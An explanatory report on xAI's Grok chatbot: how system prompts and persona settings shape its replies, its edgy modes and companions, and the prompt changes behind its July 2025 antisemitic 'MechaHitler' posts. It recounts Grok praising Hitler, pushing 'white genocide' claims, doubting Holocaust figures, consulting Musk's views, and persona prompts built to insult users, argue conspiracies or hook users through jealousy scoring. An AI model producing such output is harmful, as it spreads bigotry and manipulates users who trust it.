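# Grok's edgy persona settings and the antisemitic posts of July 2025

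## What is Grok, and how do written instructions shape what it says?

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, the artificial intelligence company Elon Musk founded in 2023, and it publicly answers questions on Musk's social network, X. On 8 July 2025 its X account praised Adolf Hitler, attacked people with Jewish surnames and took up the name "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed old instructions that a code change had added to the bot the night before. Critics instead blamed an instruction that xAI had deliberately published days earlier, which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. The dispute has lasted partly because at least one line that xAI blamed does not appear in any version of the instructions it had published by then.

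### The company, its models and the two places people meet Grok

xAI previewed Grok in November 2023. Musk had complained earlier that year that OpenAI was training ChatGPT to be politically correct, and he wanted a "maximally truth-seeking" rival. Irreverence belonged to the product from the start. X, on its help page for Grok, advertises a "rebellious streak" and names as inspirations *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* and JARVIS, the computer assistant in *Iron Man*.

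In March 2025 xAI bought X Corp., the company behind X, so one group owned both the model and the platform where it posts. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, then renamed it SpaceXAI in July and SpaceX Super Intelligence in October. This report calls the company xAI, its name in July 2025.

Grok-2 followed the original model in August 2024, Grok 3 came out in February 2025, Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and the line had reached Grok 4.7 by September 2026. Grok 3 ran the bot on 8 July 2025, and CBS News' *Musk unveils Grok 4 update* names it as the source of the antisemitic remarks. Musk presented Grok 4 in a livestream late the next day, but the launch was not a response to the scandal. According to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, a piece for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, xAI had planned the switch before the incident. On the evening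 of 8 July, the bot itself posted that "an earlier model iteration" was to blame. Such posts are weak evidence, because a language model has no record of the software that runs it.

People use Grok in two different settings. One is a private chat in a phone app, on grok.com or inside X. Other users do not see the chat unless its owner shares it, though a limited number of xAI staff may review it, according to xAI's (2025) consumer FAQ from May. In the app, users can also ask for a character, and xAI warned that the "unhinged" one might be offensive.

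The other setting is the @grok bot, the account on X that replies in public when a user tags it. heise online's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X* described tagging as a new option in March 2025, so the feature was about four months old when the antisemitic posts appeared. The replies are often under 450 characters, and everyone in the thread can read them, including the person they are about. When xAI froze the bot's account on the evening of 8 July, users could still chat with Grok in private, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*.

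In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) counted more than 7.1 million posts that called on the public bot in the last week of August 2025, and found that over three months it answered about 62% of such requests. At those rates the bot writes roughly 4.4 million replies a week, so a fault that affected one reply in ten thousand would produce about 440 bad ones. Half of the replies they sampled had 20 views or fewer after two days, but any reply can reach more people as a screenshot.

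Users also ask the bot to settle arguments, which they rarely ask of a private assistant. In the same sample, 21.7% of interactions were requests to check a fact and 12.8% were requests for opinions or advice. The researchers also observed the bot acting as arbiter, advocate or adversary between people who disagreed. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* reports on a separate working paper by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand, who found 447,083 posts between March and September 2025 that tagged the bot to ask for a fact check. Mei and her co-authors began collecting data in mid-August 2025, after Grok 4 had replaced Grok 3, so their figures describe the format better than the bot of early July.

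### How the bot puts a reply together

Every reply starts from the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. A program processes an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next word or fragment of a word. After training, the model no longer consults that text, according to xAI's consumer answers, and what it learned is stored in the weights. Grok-1 had 314 billion weights, and outsiders estimate that Grok 4 has about 1.7 trillion. The weights stay the same for all users and questions until the company installs a different version.

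Refusal, in which a model declines to do what a user asks, usually on safety grounds, also comes largely from training. Developers train the model on examples of requests it should turn down. This gives it a strong tendency to refuse such requests, which other text the model is given can strengthen or weaken.

The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before the user's message and the model reads every time it answers. Editing it does not change the model's weights. Users in a thread do not see the system prompt, but xAI promised in May 2025 to publish its prompts. The promise came after someone at the company changed the bot's instructions without authorisation and the bot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball. SpaceXAI's page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, still lists those prompts, which cover both the chat assistant and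 the @grok bot.

The GitHub page lists the collection's main language as Jinja. Programmers use Jinja to write templates, which are fixed text with slots that software fills when a request arrives. So the text that reaches the model is the output of a program, and a change to that program can alter the instructions without changing the published file.

xAI's explanation for 8 July is of this type. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the company's statement, which traces the trouble to an update in "an upstream code path" that pulled in instructions xAI had already retired. ITC.ua (2025), a Ukrainian technology site, put it more plainly: the fault lay in modules that run on top of Grok, and the language model itself had no bug. The programmer Simon Willison then went through the history of the prompts xAI had published and could not find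 one of the lines it blamed, about being unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. His finding is compatible with xAI's story, since retired text added by accident need not appear in a public file. It also means that outsiders cannot confirm the story from that file.

The software adds the thread after the instructions. Suppose one user posts something inflammatory, a second replies in kind, and a third tags the bot and types "is this true?" The third user wrote only three words, and nearly everything else the model has to work with comes from strangers. Mei and colleagues collected chains like this, made up of the post that opened the conversation, the post directly above the request, the request and the bot's answer, though shorter exchanges lacked some of these. They found that fact-check requests were more common deep in a thread and requests for opinions were more common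 near its start.

The model receives its instructions and the thread as one continuous text. Training teaches it to give the developer's instructions more authority than the rest, but the two are not strictly separated, so a hateful post earlier in the thread can still influence its reply. xAI said this happened on 8 July, when added instructions led the bot to match the tone of earlier posts instead of answering responsibly or refusing.

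According to X, Grok decides whether to search public X posts and the wider web before answering, so extremist material can also reach the model through search results, even when the thread is harmless. In a version of the bot's prompt from spring 2025, xAI told the model to treat such results as a first pass over the internet and not as its own beliefs, so the company evidently had some version of this problem in mind.

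The model then writes its answer a fragment at a time, choosing each one partly by chance from the likely continuations. The same thread with the same instructions can therefore produce different replies on different runs. A screenshot of one post shows that the bot could write it, but finding out how often it would do so takes many runs.

A chatbot may have a filter, a separate check that blocks certain replies before the public sees them. It is unclear how much filtering Grok had in early July. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reported that on the evening of 8 July Grok's account announced that xAI had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". xAI could have been adding its first check or tightening a weak one. Its consumer answers from May mention "automated content classifiers", programs that sort text into categories,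 but xAI describes them as a way to understand how people use the service and whether they break its terms. It does not claim that they stop a reply before anyone reads it.

### Setting a persona by prompt or by training

A persona is the character a model presents: its tone, attitudes and way of treating the user. A developer can change it by writing a new character into the system prompt, which takes minutes, costs almost nothing and is just as easy to undo. Training the character into the weights takes much longer, because the developer has to assemble examples, run the training and test the result. The trained persona also lasts until the developer trains the model again or goes back to an older version.

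Grok's selectable characters consist mostly of written prompts. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that Grok's website leaked the prompts for several of them, including a therapist, a romantic anime companion and a conspiracy theorist instructed to convince users that a secret cabal controls the world.

The New York Times ran the best public test of how far a prompt can move a model's answers, and The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes the method. Reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research centre at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through its API, which lets programmers send requests directly. They supplied system prompts that xAI had used at different dates and compared the answers. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok with its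 mid-May prompt declined to judge without neutral statistics. With the prompt of 6 July, which contained the "politically incorrect" line, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. The version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers, close to those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini.

By 11 July more than half of Grok's answers to the survey questions had moved to the right, but about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, had moved to the left, according to the Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school that owns PolitiFact, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how these systems respond, and compared the instruction to turning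 a dial. His first point holds up well, but the dial is a poor comparison because a third of the answers moved against the wishes of Grok's owner. The survey questions also weren't asked in a hostile thread, so the test is evidence about political slant and only indirectly about praise for Hitler.

On the morning of 8 July, before the worst posts became news, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that users were complaining of a new slant in Grok's answers. Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI's capabilities and dangers, attributed the shift to the new system prompt. He said that changing the prompt can alter a model's behaviour quickly, without a full update.

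xAI used both methods on another fault the same month. Users found that Grok 4 tended to look up Musk's opinions before it answered sensitive questions. The company added a note to the system prompt and, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) relates, said that a fix to the underlying model was "in the works". The prompt served as the quick patch while the slower repair to the weights went on behind it.

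The posts of 8 July probably came from a change to Grok's prompt. According to xAI, the bad instructions went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and lasted 16 hours, and the company fixed the problem by removing them and rebuilding the code around them. Changes that fast are much more likely to come from edited instructions than from retraining. A change to the weights cannot be ruled out entirely, since a company can install a newly trained version at any time, and Musk's announcement on 4 July that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" could refer to new instructions, further training or both.

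Even if only the prompt changed, the model's weights also shaped the posts. None of the three lines that xAI singled out mentions Hitler or Jews, so that content must have come from the thread, from search results, or from the model's training data, which according to Mahadevan included posts on X. On 9 July Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", a disposition that depends a good deal on training. A model trained to refuse more consistently might not have written the posts, even with the same three lines in its prompt.

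## Which irreverent modes did xAI build into Grok?

In *Announcing Grok* (2023), published on 3 November, xAI said Grok would answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject, and asked people who hate humour not to use it. Over the next two years, the company built on that offer with a series of edgy modes, persona settings that make Grok deliberately vulgar or provocative. The modes grew ruder and began to insult users.

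### Fun Mode, 2023 to 2024

xAI first released Grok to a limited number of people in the United States, calling it "a very early beta product". The name comes from a verb coined by the novelist Robert Heinlein that means to understand by intuition or empathy, according to The Conversation's *Grok is Elon Musk's new sassy, foul-mouthed AI*. In a post reproduced in SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk's AI startup xAI unveils Grok, its first generative AI chatbot*, Musk called Grok "based", internet slang for being unashamed of unpopular opinions, and said it loved sarcasm.

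Paying X subscribers could put Grok into Fun Mode, which the chatbot described as "edgy" and Vice described as "incredibly cringey". An X employee shared an exchange in which a user asked when it is appropriate to listen to Christmas music and requested a vulgar answer. Grok replied "whenever the hell you want" and made a crude suggestion for anyone who disagreed.

Elizabeth Lopatto found Grok unfunny in her review for The Verge. She compared its answers to Cards Against Humanity, a party game of deliberately tasteless jokes, and noticed that they were never aggressive toward the person asking, as a funny person's would be. By that standard Grok was too tame, while critics of every later mode complained of the opposite.

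xAI removed Fun Mode in December 2024, the same month it opened Grok to free users. The company did not start publishing its prompts until May 2025, so there is no official text of what it had told Fun Mode to do, and outsiders can only judge the setting by its replies.

### Why Musk wanted a ruder chatbot, and what Rozado found

Musk and xAI complained that rival chatbots refuse too many harmless requests and lean left. Musk illustrated the first complaint with a screenshot of Grok's joking answer to a request for a cocaine recipe. He said that Grok gave only information anyone could find with an ordinary web search. That is a fair defence of answering factual questions, but it doesn't help much with insults, which aren't information the user could have looked up.

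Musk had told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that it was deadly to train an AI to be "woke", which he equated with lying. In its milder launch statement, xAI said it wanted its tools to be useful to people "of all backgrounds and political views". That goal may not be fully attainable. Jeremy Blackburn, a computing professor at Binghamton University, told PolitiFact that developers align every model to some set of ideals or preferences.

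Early Grok's test answers did not match Musk's politics. In December 2023 the research scientist David Rozado gave it the Political Compass, an online test of more than 60 questions that scores economic views from left to right and social views from authoritarian to libertarian. Business Insider's *Elon Musk vows to change his AI chatbot* (2023) reported that Grok and ChatGPT both scored as left-leaning and libertarian, with Grok apparently a little further left. Musk replied that the chart of the results exaggerated the situation but that xAI was "taking immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral". According to a second Business Insider report, he later said the test did not seem accurate.

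In a Washington Post article that the Press Herald carried, Rozado agreed that the chart put Grok further left than some of his other tests had. Other researchers in the article doubted that such questionnaires work well on chatbots at all. For a later paper, Rozado gave 11 political tests to 24 models. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's chatbot Grok leans much further to the left* reports that the tests classed the answers of most of the assistants, including Grok, as left of centre. Marginal Revolution's *What is the political orientation of GROK?* (2023) quotes Rozado as concluding only that Grok's answers "tend to often be left of center".

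A chatbot sold as sarcastic and unfiltered can still have politics much like ChatGPT's. Rozado thought the likely reason was that xAI and OpenAI had trained their models on similar text from the internet. Musk was still unhappy a year and a half later. In July 2025, he posted that he was "working on fixing" Grok's wokeness, according to the Times passage in FlowingData.

### The unhinged voice, February 2025

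xAI described its next edgy mode well before anyone could use it. B&T's *Musk's Grok goes off the rails* quotes the company's FAQ page, which promised replies that would be "objectionable, inappropriate, and offensive", in the manner of an amateur stand-up comic still learning the craft. Musk had by then been teasing the idea for nearly a year.

The "unhinged" mode arrived in late February 2025 as one of several personalities in Grok 3's voice feature. According to AIN's *xAI releases an 'unhinged' voice mode for Grok 3* (2025), the others included a storyteller, a meditation guide, a conspiracy theorist and an unlicensed therapist. Ars Technica, as quoted by Joe.My.God., also lists a "Sexy" mode, which xAI marked as 18+. According to Techzine's *Grok curses and screams as uncensored ChatGPT alternative*, all the personalities used the same default female voice.

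By default, the unhinged voice constantly swore at users and belittled them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI screams louder than the competition* reports that it required an iPhone and a subscription to Premium+ or SuperGrok, the expensive tiers of X and Grok. In the best-known recording, the AI researcher Riley Goodside kept interrupting Grok to ask it to yell louder. Grok screamed for 30 seconds, insulted him and hung up. TechRadar's *Grok 3's voice mode is unhinged, and that's the point* treats this as the mode working as xAI intended, which seems right, since Goodside had chosen an abusive character and asked it to shout.

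OpenAI also ran into strange behaviour while testing a voice mode, including a case where the model cloned a user's voice. It spent months with a small group of testers and fixed most such problems before release. OpenAI had not planned that behaviour, whereas xAI was selling some surprising behaviour that it had built in deliberately. The difference matters for judging the scream, but it doesn't tell us how well xAI could have caught behaviour it did not intend.

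### Ani and Bad Rudi, July 2025

Musk announced Grok's companions on 14 July 2025, six days after the bot called itself MechaHitler. Engadget's *Grok's AI chatbot now includes companions for you to 'romance'* describes them as animated characters for paid subscribers: Ani, a flirtatious anime-style young woman, and Rudy, a red panda. Musk called the release a soft launch and said he would make the feature easier to turn on.

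Grok's companion Rudy came in two versions. The Tom's Guide article *I tried Grok's new companion feature* reports that the standard one told bedtime stories in a soft voice, and that users could switch to "bad Rudy", who swore and hurled insults.

In *Grok Companion Extracted Params*, the GitHub user cyoungberg copied what appear to be the app's settings for these characters. The two pandas share the same stock greetings ("Tail wiggling with joy!") and the same instructions for drawing a children's-book background. But in their system prompts, xAI told the gentle version to speak as if to children and the other to be "an agent of pure, undiluted chaos", an "equal-opportunity offender" who insults everyone on sight.

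The file is unofficial, but reporters' accounts of the character support it. NBC News tested Bad Rudy and reviewed other users' videos, and according to The American Bazaar, the panda talked of stealing a yacht, bombing banks and putting whiskey in babies' formula. The prompt in the file also mentions a stolen yacht and whiskey in a baby's formula, so some of the panda's most shocking lines look like close variations on examples that xAI's writers had supplied.

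Other replies have a less obvious origin. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* mentions companions describing the destruction of schools and synagogues, and neither appears in the panda's prompt. Users may have raised those subjects, but the prompt contains no visible rule against threats or bigotry that might have stopped the character from joining in. It refers to further instructions that the file doesn't include, so xAI may have placed limits there.

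xAI gave Ani a different sort of excess. It told her to act as a jealous, possessive girlfriend in a codependent relationship with the user, and it attached a scoring system. After each exchange, a separate prompt has the model grade the user's approach: at the opening stage a light romantic remark earns 5 to 10 points, and rudeness costs 3 to 8. The running total changes her tone of voice, from downhearted near zero to intimate above 75. Bad Rudy drove people away as a joke, while Ani rewarded them for staying.

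On the day of the launch, after users had shared many of the panda's insults, Musk posted that he was tuning the character to be "less scary and more funny" and had renamed him Rudi, according to The Express Tribune's *Elon Musk adjusts Grok's AI panda after its foul-mouthed roasts*. Bad Rudi was still one of the app's five companions in February 2026. TechDevNotes' *Rudi* notes that both pandas had their own X accounts and phone numbers, and that all users of the iPhone app could now exchange text messages with Rudi.

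The most serious criticism concerned children. *Elon Musk's AI Grok offers sexualized anime bot*, an article reproduced by Inbox.lv, reported in July 2025 that users could reach the companions even with the app in "kids mode". *Grok and @grok on X*, an assessment by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, found that users could get around the age check by lying. Users who gave an age under 18 were supposed to get only the default chat, two children's voice modes and Good Rudi, but in long conversations Good Rudi began to reply in the adult companions' voices and let teenagers into material meant for adults. The case for edgy modes depends on adults choosing them, and xAI did little to ensure that only adults could.

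### The prompts that leaked in August 2025, and the personas of 2026

A month after the companions launched, Grok's website leaked several prompts, including the one for the conspiracy theorist. It told the model to play a character who spent its days browsing 4chan, an anonymous message board known for extreme content, and watching Infowars, a conspiracy channel. The character sincerely believed its claims, though "most people would call" it a lunatic. The prompt also told the model to ask follow-up questions to "keep the human engaged", according to 404 Media.

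Social Media Today treated this persona as still in development. But Grok had offered a conspiracy voice since February, so users already had access to something similar.

MediaPost's *xAI Developing 'Conspiracy Theorist' Companions, And More* reports that the exposed prompt for the "unhinged comedian" instructed the model, largely in capitals, to be crazy and come up with insane ideas. Prompt Master's *xAI Grok System Prompts*, an unofficial guide, has a longer comedian prompt that calls for swearing, dark jokes and shocking opinions, and tells the character never to apologise. The comedian may "roast anyone mercilessly except for the user", but must never say anything racist or sexist or encourage violence. These rules are short, and no published test shows how well Grok follows them, but they do show that somebody at xAI had thought about the difference between vulgarity and bigotry.

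Critics worried that such characters could harm people who took them seriously. OECD's *Leaked Grok AI Prompts Reveal Risky and Harmful Personas* (2025), an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, classed the affair as a hazard, meaning it could plausibly lead to harm but no one had confirmed any. I think that is about right for the leak itself, which revealed the personas' instructions but no evidence that anyone had been harmed. The risk is easier to see with the persona told to convince people that a secret global cabal exists, because a user who already half believes the theory gets a chatbot that patiently argues for it and never concedes a point.

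By 2026 xAI had written several polite personas alongside the rude ones. *Grok Personas*, a page copied in April 2026 from the unofficial collection *System Prompts Leaks*, lists six: a romantic companion for adults, the unhinged comedian, a loyal friend, a homework helper, "Not a Doctor" and "Not a Therapist". Each has its own complete system prompt. The page describes the comedian's style as "chaotic, savage, anti-woke", so this character has a political edge as well as a vulgar one. The collection's front page also lists Grok 4.2, a model from February 2026, "with personality variations". Because the collection is unofficial and an entry can remain after the product it describes is gone, these pages are better evidence of the kinds of persona xAI wrote than of what a subscriber would find in the app today.

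### Choosing a persona and meeting one by default

Fun Mode, the unhinged voice and Bad Rudi were all opt-in settings, which stay off until the user turns them on, rather than defaults, which apply to everyone who does nothing. An adult who picks Bad Rudi, an insulting panda, in a private chat knows the character is comic, hears the insults alone and can close the app. If the panda says something vile about a stranger, the stranger normally never hears it.

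The @grok bot on X, by contrast, follows one set of instructions, written by xAI, in every thread where somebody tags it. The person who tags it has asked for a reply but not for any particular persona, and the person discussed in the reply and other readers may not have asked for anything. Many readers are there for a fact check, so they have little reason to read a provocative answer as a comedian's act. In July 2025, xAI told the bot not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, a change that Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes as a weekend update. No user had selected that setting, and none could switch it off.

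The line between the two is not always clear. People post recordings of private chats, as Goodside did, and Bad Rudi's X account is public, although someone who follows an account with that name has a fair idea of what to expect. Consent also covers only the person who gives it. In the sexualised-image scandal that *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* covers, users asked Grok for pictures of other people.

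Even so, the same sentence in a prompt carries a different risk in a private chat than in a public post, and xAI's written safeguards did not reflect that difference. The copied prompt for the comedian, who performs for one listener at a time, flatly bans racist material. Willison (2025) reproduces the three lines that xAI later blamed for the bot's public posts, and none of them contains such a ban.

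## How did xAI rewrite Grok's instructions before 8 July 2025?

Between February and early July 2025, outsiders noticed at least four politically sensitive changes to the instructions behind Grok's ordinary answers. xAI openly made one to stop an embarrassing reply, and it blamed two more on staff acting without permission. xAI itself wrote and published the last, which contained the "politically incorrect" line, on 6 July, two days before Grok praised Hitler.

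### February: Musk, Trump and "misinformation"

Within days of Grok 3's release, users asked it who deserved the death penalty and shared screenshots in which it named Trump or Musk. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder who ran xAI's engineering, called this a "really terrible and bad failure". According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), the company added a line to the prompt that stopped Grok from commenting on the subject, and said it would fix the problem permanently once it had found the cause.

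Developers often patch chatbots this way. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites a review in which Drew Breunig found many such "hotfixes" in the 17,000-word prompt for Claude, a rival chatbot made by Anthropic. The death-penalty patch was crude but easy to defend, since a chatbot should not choose people to execute.

The next change was much harder to defend. On 23 February, users who had asked Grok to show its reasoning about the biggest spreaders of misinformation found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". MacRumors (2025) reproduces an X post that shows this line in the part of the prompt about search results. The line therefore made Grok discard evidence before it began to answer, rather than telling it to defend the two men, and a user who read only the reply would have had no sign that anything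 was missing.

Babuschkin confirmed the change. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that an employee had pushed it through "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". The employee had come from OpenAI and, he said, hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also said that Musk "was not involved at any point" and that xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out.

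Babuschkin also argued that the system was working as it should because users could read the prompt. He was partly right, since users did catch the line after it reportedly slipped past xAI's own review. But the same prompt told Grok never to display its instructions, which Babuschkin said was meant to stop the model from reciting them by accident.

Grok briefly went back to naming Musk and Trump. By 13 April, both Grok 2 and Grok 3 were answering The Decoder's writer that it was hard to identify the biggest spreader of misinformation on X, however he phrased the question. xAI said that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that the company may have retrained the model or adjusted the probabilities of its outputs. Nobody at xAI confirmed either, though Babuschkin replied "Good point" to a call for openness about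 such methods. A published prompt therefore shows only one of the ways a developer can change a chatbot's politics.

### 14 May: "white genocide" and the Holocaust

xAI said someone changed the @grok bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. For several hours that day, the bot brought up "white genocide", the unfounded claim that there is an organised campaign to kill white South African farmers, in threads about Medicaid cuts, the renaming of HBO Max and a baseball pitcher's salary. It often started on topic and then changed the subject. When users complained, it apologised and then wrote more about South Africa. Many of the replies were deleted.

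xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Late on 15 May it said that an "unauthorized modification" had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", against its "internal policies and core values". It did not name the person responsible. Suspicion fell on Musk, who was born in South Africa and often posts claims of this kind himself, but there is no public evidence that he made or ordered the change.

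The only text of the instruction comes from Grok. According to *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the chatbot said it had been told to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real" and to mention it "even if the query is unrelated". That matches what the bot did, but it's weak evidence, because a chatbot explaining its own strange replies can easily invent an instruction that fits them.

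Changing a model's internals can also cause a fixation like this. In 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge at every opportunity, after its researchers found the model's internal representation of the bridge and amplified it. Platformer points out that this takes far more work than editing text. Two computer scientists told 404 Media that someone making a very fast change, with no regard for the rest of the system, would likely make it in the system prompt. xAI also blamed the prompt, so there is little reason to look for a more elaborate cause.

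On 15 May Grok said it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives", though it called the scale of the tragedy undeniable. The DeepLearning.AI article reports that xAI attributed the reply to the same unauthorised change, but The Decoder reported on 19 May that the company had not clarified the matter. The dates also cast some doubt on a single cause, because the South African replies had apparently stopped the day before.

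### The controls xAI promised, and the prompt it published

Along with its explanation, xAI promised to do three things:

- publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where anyone could read and criticise them;
- add checks so that no employee could change the prompt without review, because whoever made the May change had got round the existing code review;
- set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock and respond to bad ones that its automated systems had missed.

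None of these commitments included testing a new prompt before it went live. Reviewers can confirm that the right people approved an edit, but they learn little about its effects unless they also run the new prompt on a wide range of questions and threads.

xAI published the prompts promptly. In *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, The Verge found that only xAI and Anthropic, of the major AI companies it checked, had published theirs. The prompt for the @grok bot began its description of the character with "You are extremely skeptical" and instructed the model not to defer blindly to "mainstream authority or media". A separate prompt, for a button that explains posts on X, called for "truthful and based insights" that challenged mainstream narratives where necessary.

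This wording suggests another explanation for the Holocaust reply. If the live prompt on 15 May contained the same lines, xAI had already instructed Grok to distrust established authorities, and Grok described the six million figure as something that "mainstream sources" claim. A person given that instruction would know that it didn't apply to one of the best-documented crimes in history, but xAI had written no exception into those lines, so Grok had to rely on its training to supply one. This is an inference from the wording, and nobody has shown that the lines caused the reply.

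The Decoder reported that by 21 May Grok was answering questions about South Africa and the Holocaust from mainstream academic sources. The sceptical persona could evidently produce sound answers as well as bad ones, so it was easy to conclude that the problem had gone.

### June: "parroting legacy media"

Musk next complained about a correct answer on political violence in the United States. In June, Grok told a user that since 2016 the right had been responsible for more frequent and deadlier violence than the left. According to Michigan Public, this has been true since at least 2001. Musk accused the bot of "parroting legacy media" and objected to its use of sources such as Rolling Stone and the liberal watchdog Media Matters.

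Musk said he would use a future Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", filling gaps and removing mistakes. On 21 June he asked X users to post statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" for xAI to use in training. Czopek found that the replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real, that Michelle Obama is a man and that COVID-19 vaccines caused millions of unexplained deaths.

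Musk had objected to the quality of Grok's sources, but the people he turned to were plainly worse. Whether any of their posts reached the model's training data before July is unknown. His plan to rewrite the corpus of human knowledge would have changed the model's weights. xAI had no realistic chance of finishing that rewrite in two weeks, but it could rewrite the prompt in an afternoon.

### 4 to 6 July: the new lines

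Musk posted on Friday 4 July that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users "should notice a difference", but he did not say what had changed.

The new instructions appeared in the public file that weekend, though sources date them differently. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives Monday 7 July, citing Lucas Hansen of CivAI. Michigan Public dates the update to Sunday, and Business Today's *Elon Musk's Grok gets updated to become a 'politically incorrect' chatbot* (2025) dates it to Sunday evening. The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* gives the most exact time, reporting that xAI added the lines at 7:01 p.m. Eastern time on Sunday 6 July. Such an exact time probably comes from GitHub's log of changes, so Sunday is the better date for publication.

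That still doesn't show when the bot began to follow them. Willison describes xAI's process for updating the public file as manual, so the log records when somebody posted the text, and the live bot may have switched earlier or later. The change could have taken effect on the Monday Hansen mentions.

The uncertainty matters because Grok repeated an antisemitic stereotype about Jewish executives in Hollywood after Musk's announcement but before the new lines became public. Grok may already have been running the new lines. xAI may also have made another change that it didn't publish, as The Verge noted at the time, or the older prompt may have been enough to produce the remark, given what Grok had said about the Holocaust in May. The current evidence doesn't show which explanation is correct.

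The main differences in wording between the two published prompts are these:

| Subject | The bot's prompt in May | Lines added on 6 July |
|---|---|---|
| The media | "You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media" | "Assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" |
| Contested claims | Stick to "core beliefs of truth-seeking and neutrality" | "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", if "well substantiated" |
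| Sources | Search results "are NOT your beliefs" | For current events, subjective claims or statistics, find "diverse sources representing all parties" |

In May, xAI told Grok not to trust the media automatically, which still allowed it to accept a convincing newspaper account. In July, xAI told it to start by assuming that opinions in the media are biased. Read strictly, the new line covers only subjective viewpoints, not factual reporting. But the model has to distinguish between the two, and Musk's complaint in June had been about a factual claim.

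Some early replies suggest the effect of this change. Before the worst posts, one user shared a reply in which Grok said that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. It also referred to "needed reforms like Project 2025", Heritage's plan for a conservative administration. The new line didn't instruct Grok to discount Heritage, because a think tank isn't the media, although Heritage's opinions are at least as partisan as a newspaper's.

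The "politically incorrect" line permitted such claims as long as they were well supported. Some accounts leave out that condition. The Decoder, for example, paraphrases the instruction as "be politically incorrect", which turns a permission into an order. With the condition, the line is close to something most journalists would accept, since a well-supported claim doesn't become false because it offends people. Researchers have also treated it as unremarkable. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of how to detect ideological bias in language models, used the Grok 4 chat assistant's prompt, which contained the same sentence, as its neutral baseline.

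xAI did not say what counted as substantiation, so the model had to judge that itself in the few seconds it took to write a public reply, using whatever its search and the thread supplied. The line about media bias also weakened the requirement. If the strongest objections to a claim came from newspaper commentators, and the model assumed those commentators were biased, the claim would look better supported than it was. The instructions gave no such warning about posts on X, which the bot also searched.

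xAI did tell the model to look for sources representing all parties, which ought to have helped. Yet this asks for a range of opinion and not for reliability, and on a topic such as Jewish influence in Hollywood the "parties" include antisemites.

The new lines also told Grok not to mention its instructions unless someone asked directly. Anyone could read them on GitHub, but most people who saw Grok's replies on X had no reason to look there. This time, no rogue employee was responsible for the published text. xAI had posted it publicly where it had promised to, so it did not violate the controls from May.

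### What the New York Times test found

The New York Times tested xAI's successive prompts from May to July with 41 political questions. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* says that the reporters asked the questions repeatedly, which matters because a single changed answer could be chance. *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025), from the public radio programme Here & Now, puts the total at thousands of answers.

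By 11 July, more than half of the 41 answers had moved right, mostly those about government and the economy. About a third had moved left, which leaves roughly half a dozen that hardly moved. The Decoder reports only that Grok "still leaned left" on social topics, but according to the Times passage quoted by FlowingData, those answers had shifted further left while xAI was pushing Grok to the right. This widened the gap between Grok's economic and social views.

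The clearest reversal was on political violence. Grok declined to judge under the May prompt but blamed the left under the 6 July one, citing "data and analysis". The Decoder notes that multiple studies support the view that right-wing violence tends to be deadlier, the claim Musk had complained about in June. So the instruction to make only well-substantiated claims did not prevent Grok from making a poorly substantiated one.

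Grok declined to judge when the Times ran the May prompt, but the live bot had given a definite answer to a similar question in June, when that prompt was presumably still in force. The user's wording, the surrounding thread, search results or chance could account for the difference. The test is a good guide to the direction in which the prompts pushed Grok, but a rougher one to what it would have told a particular user.

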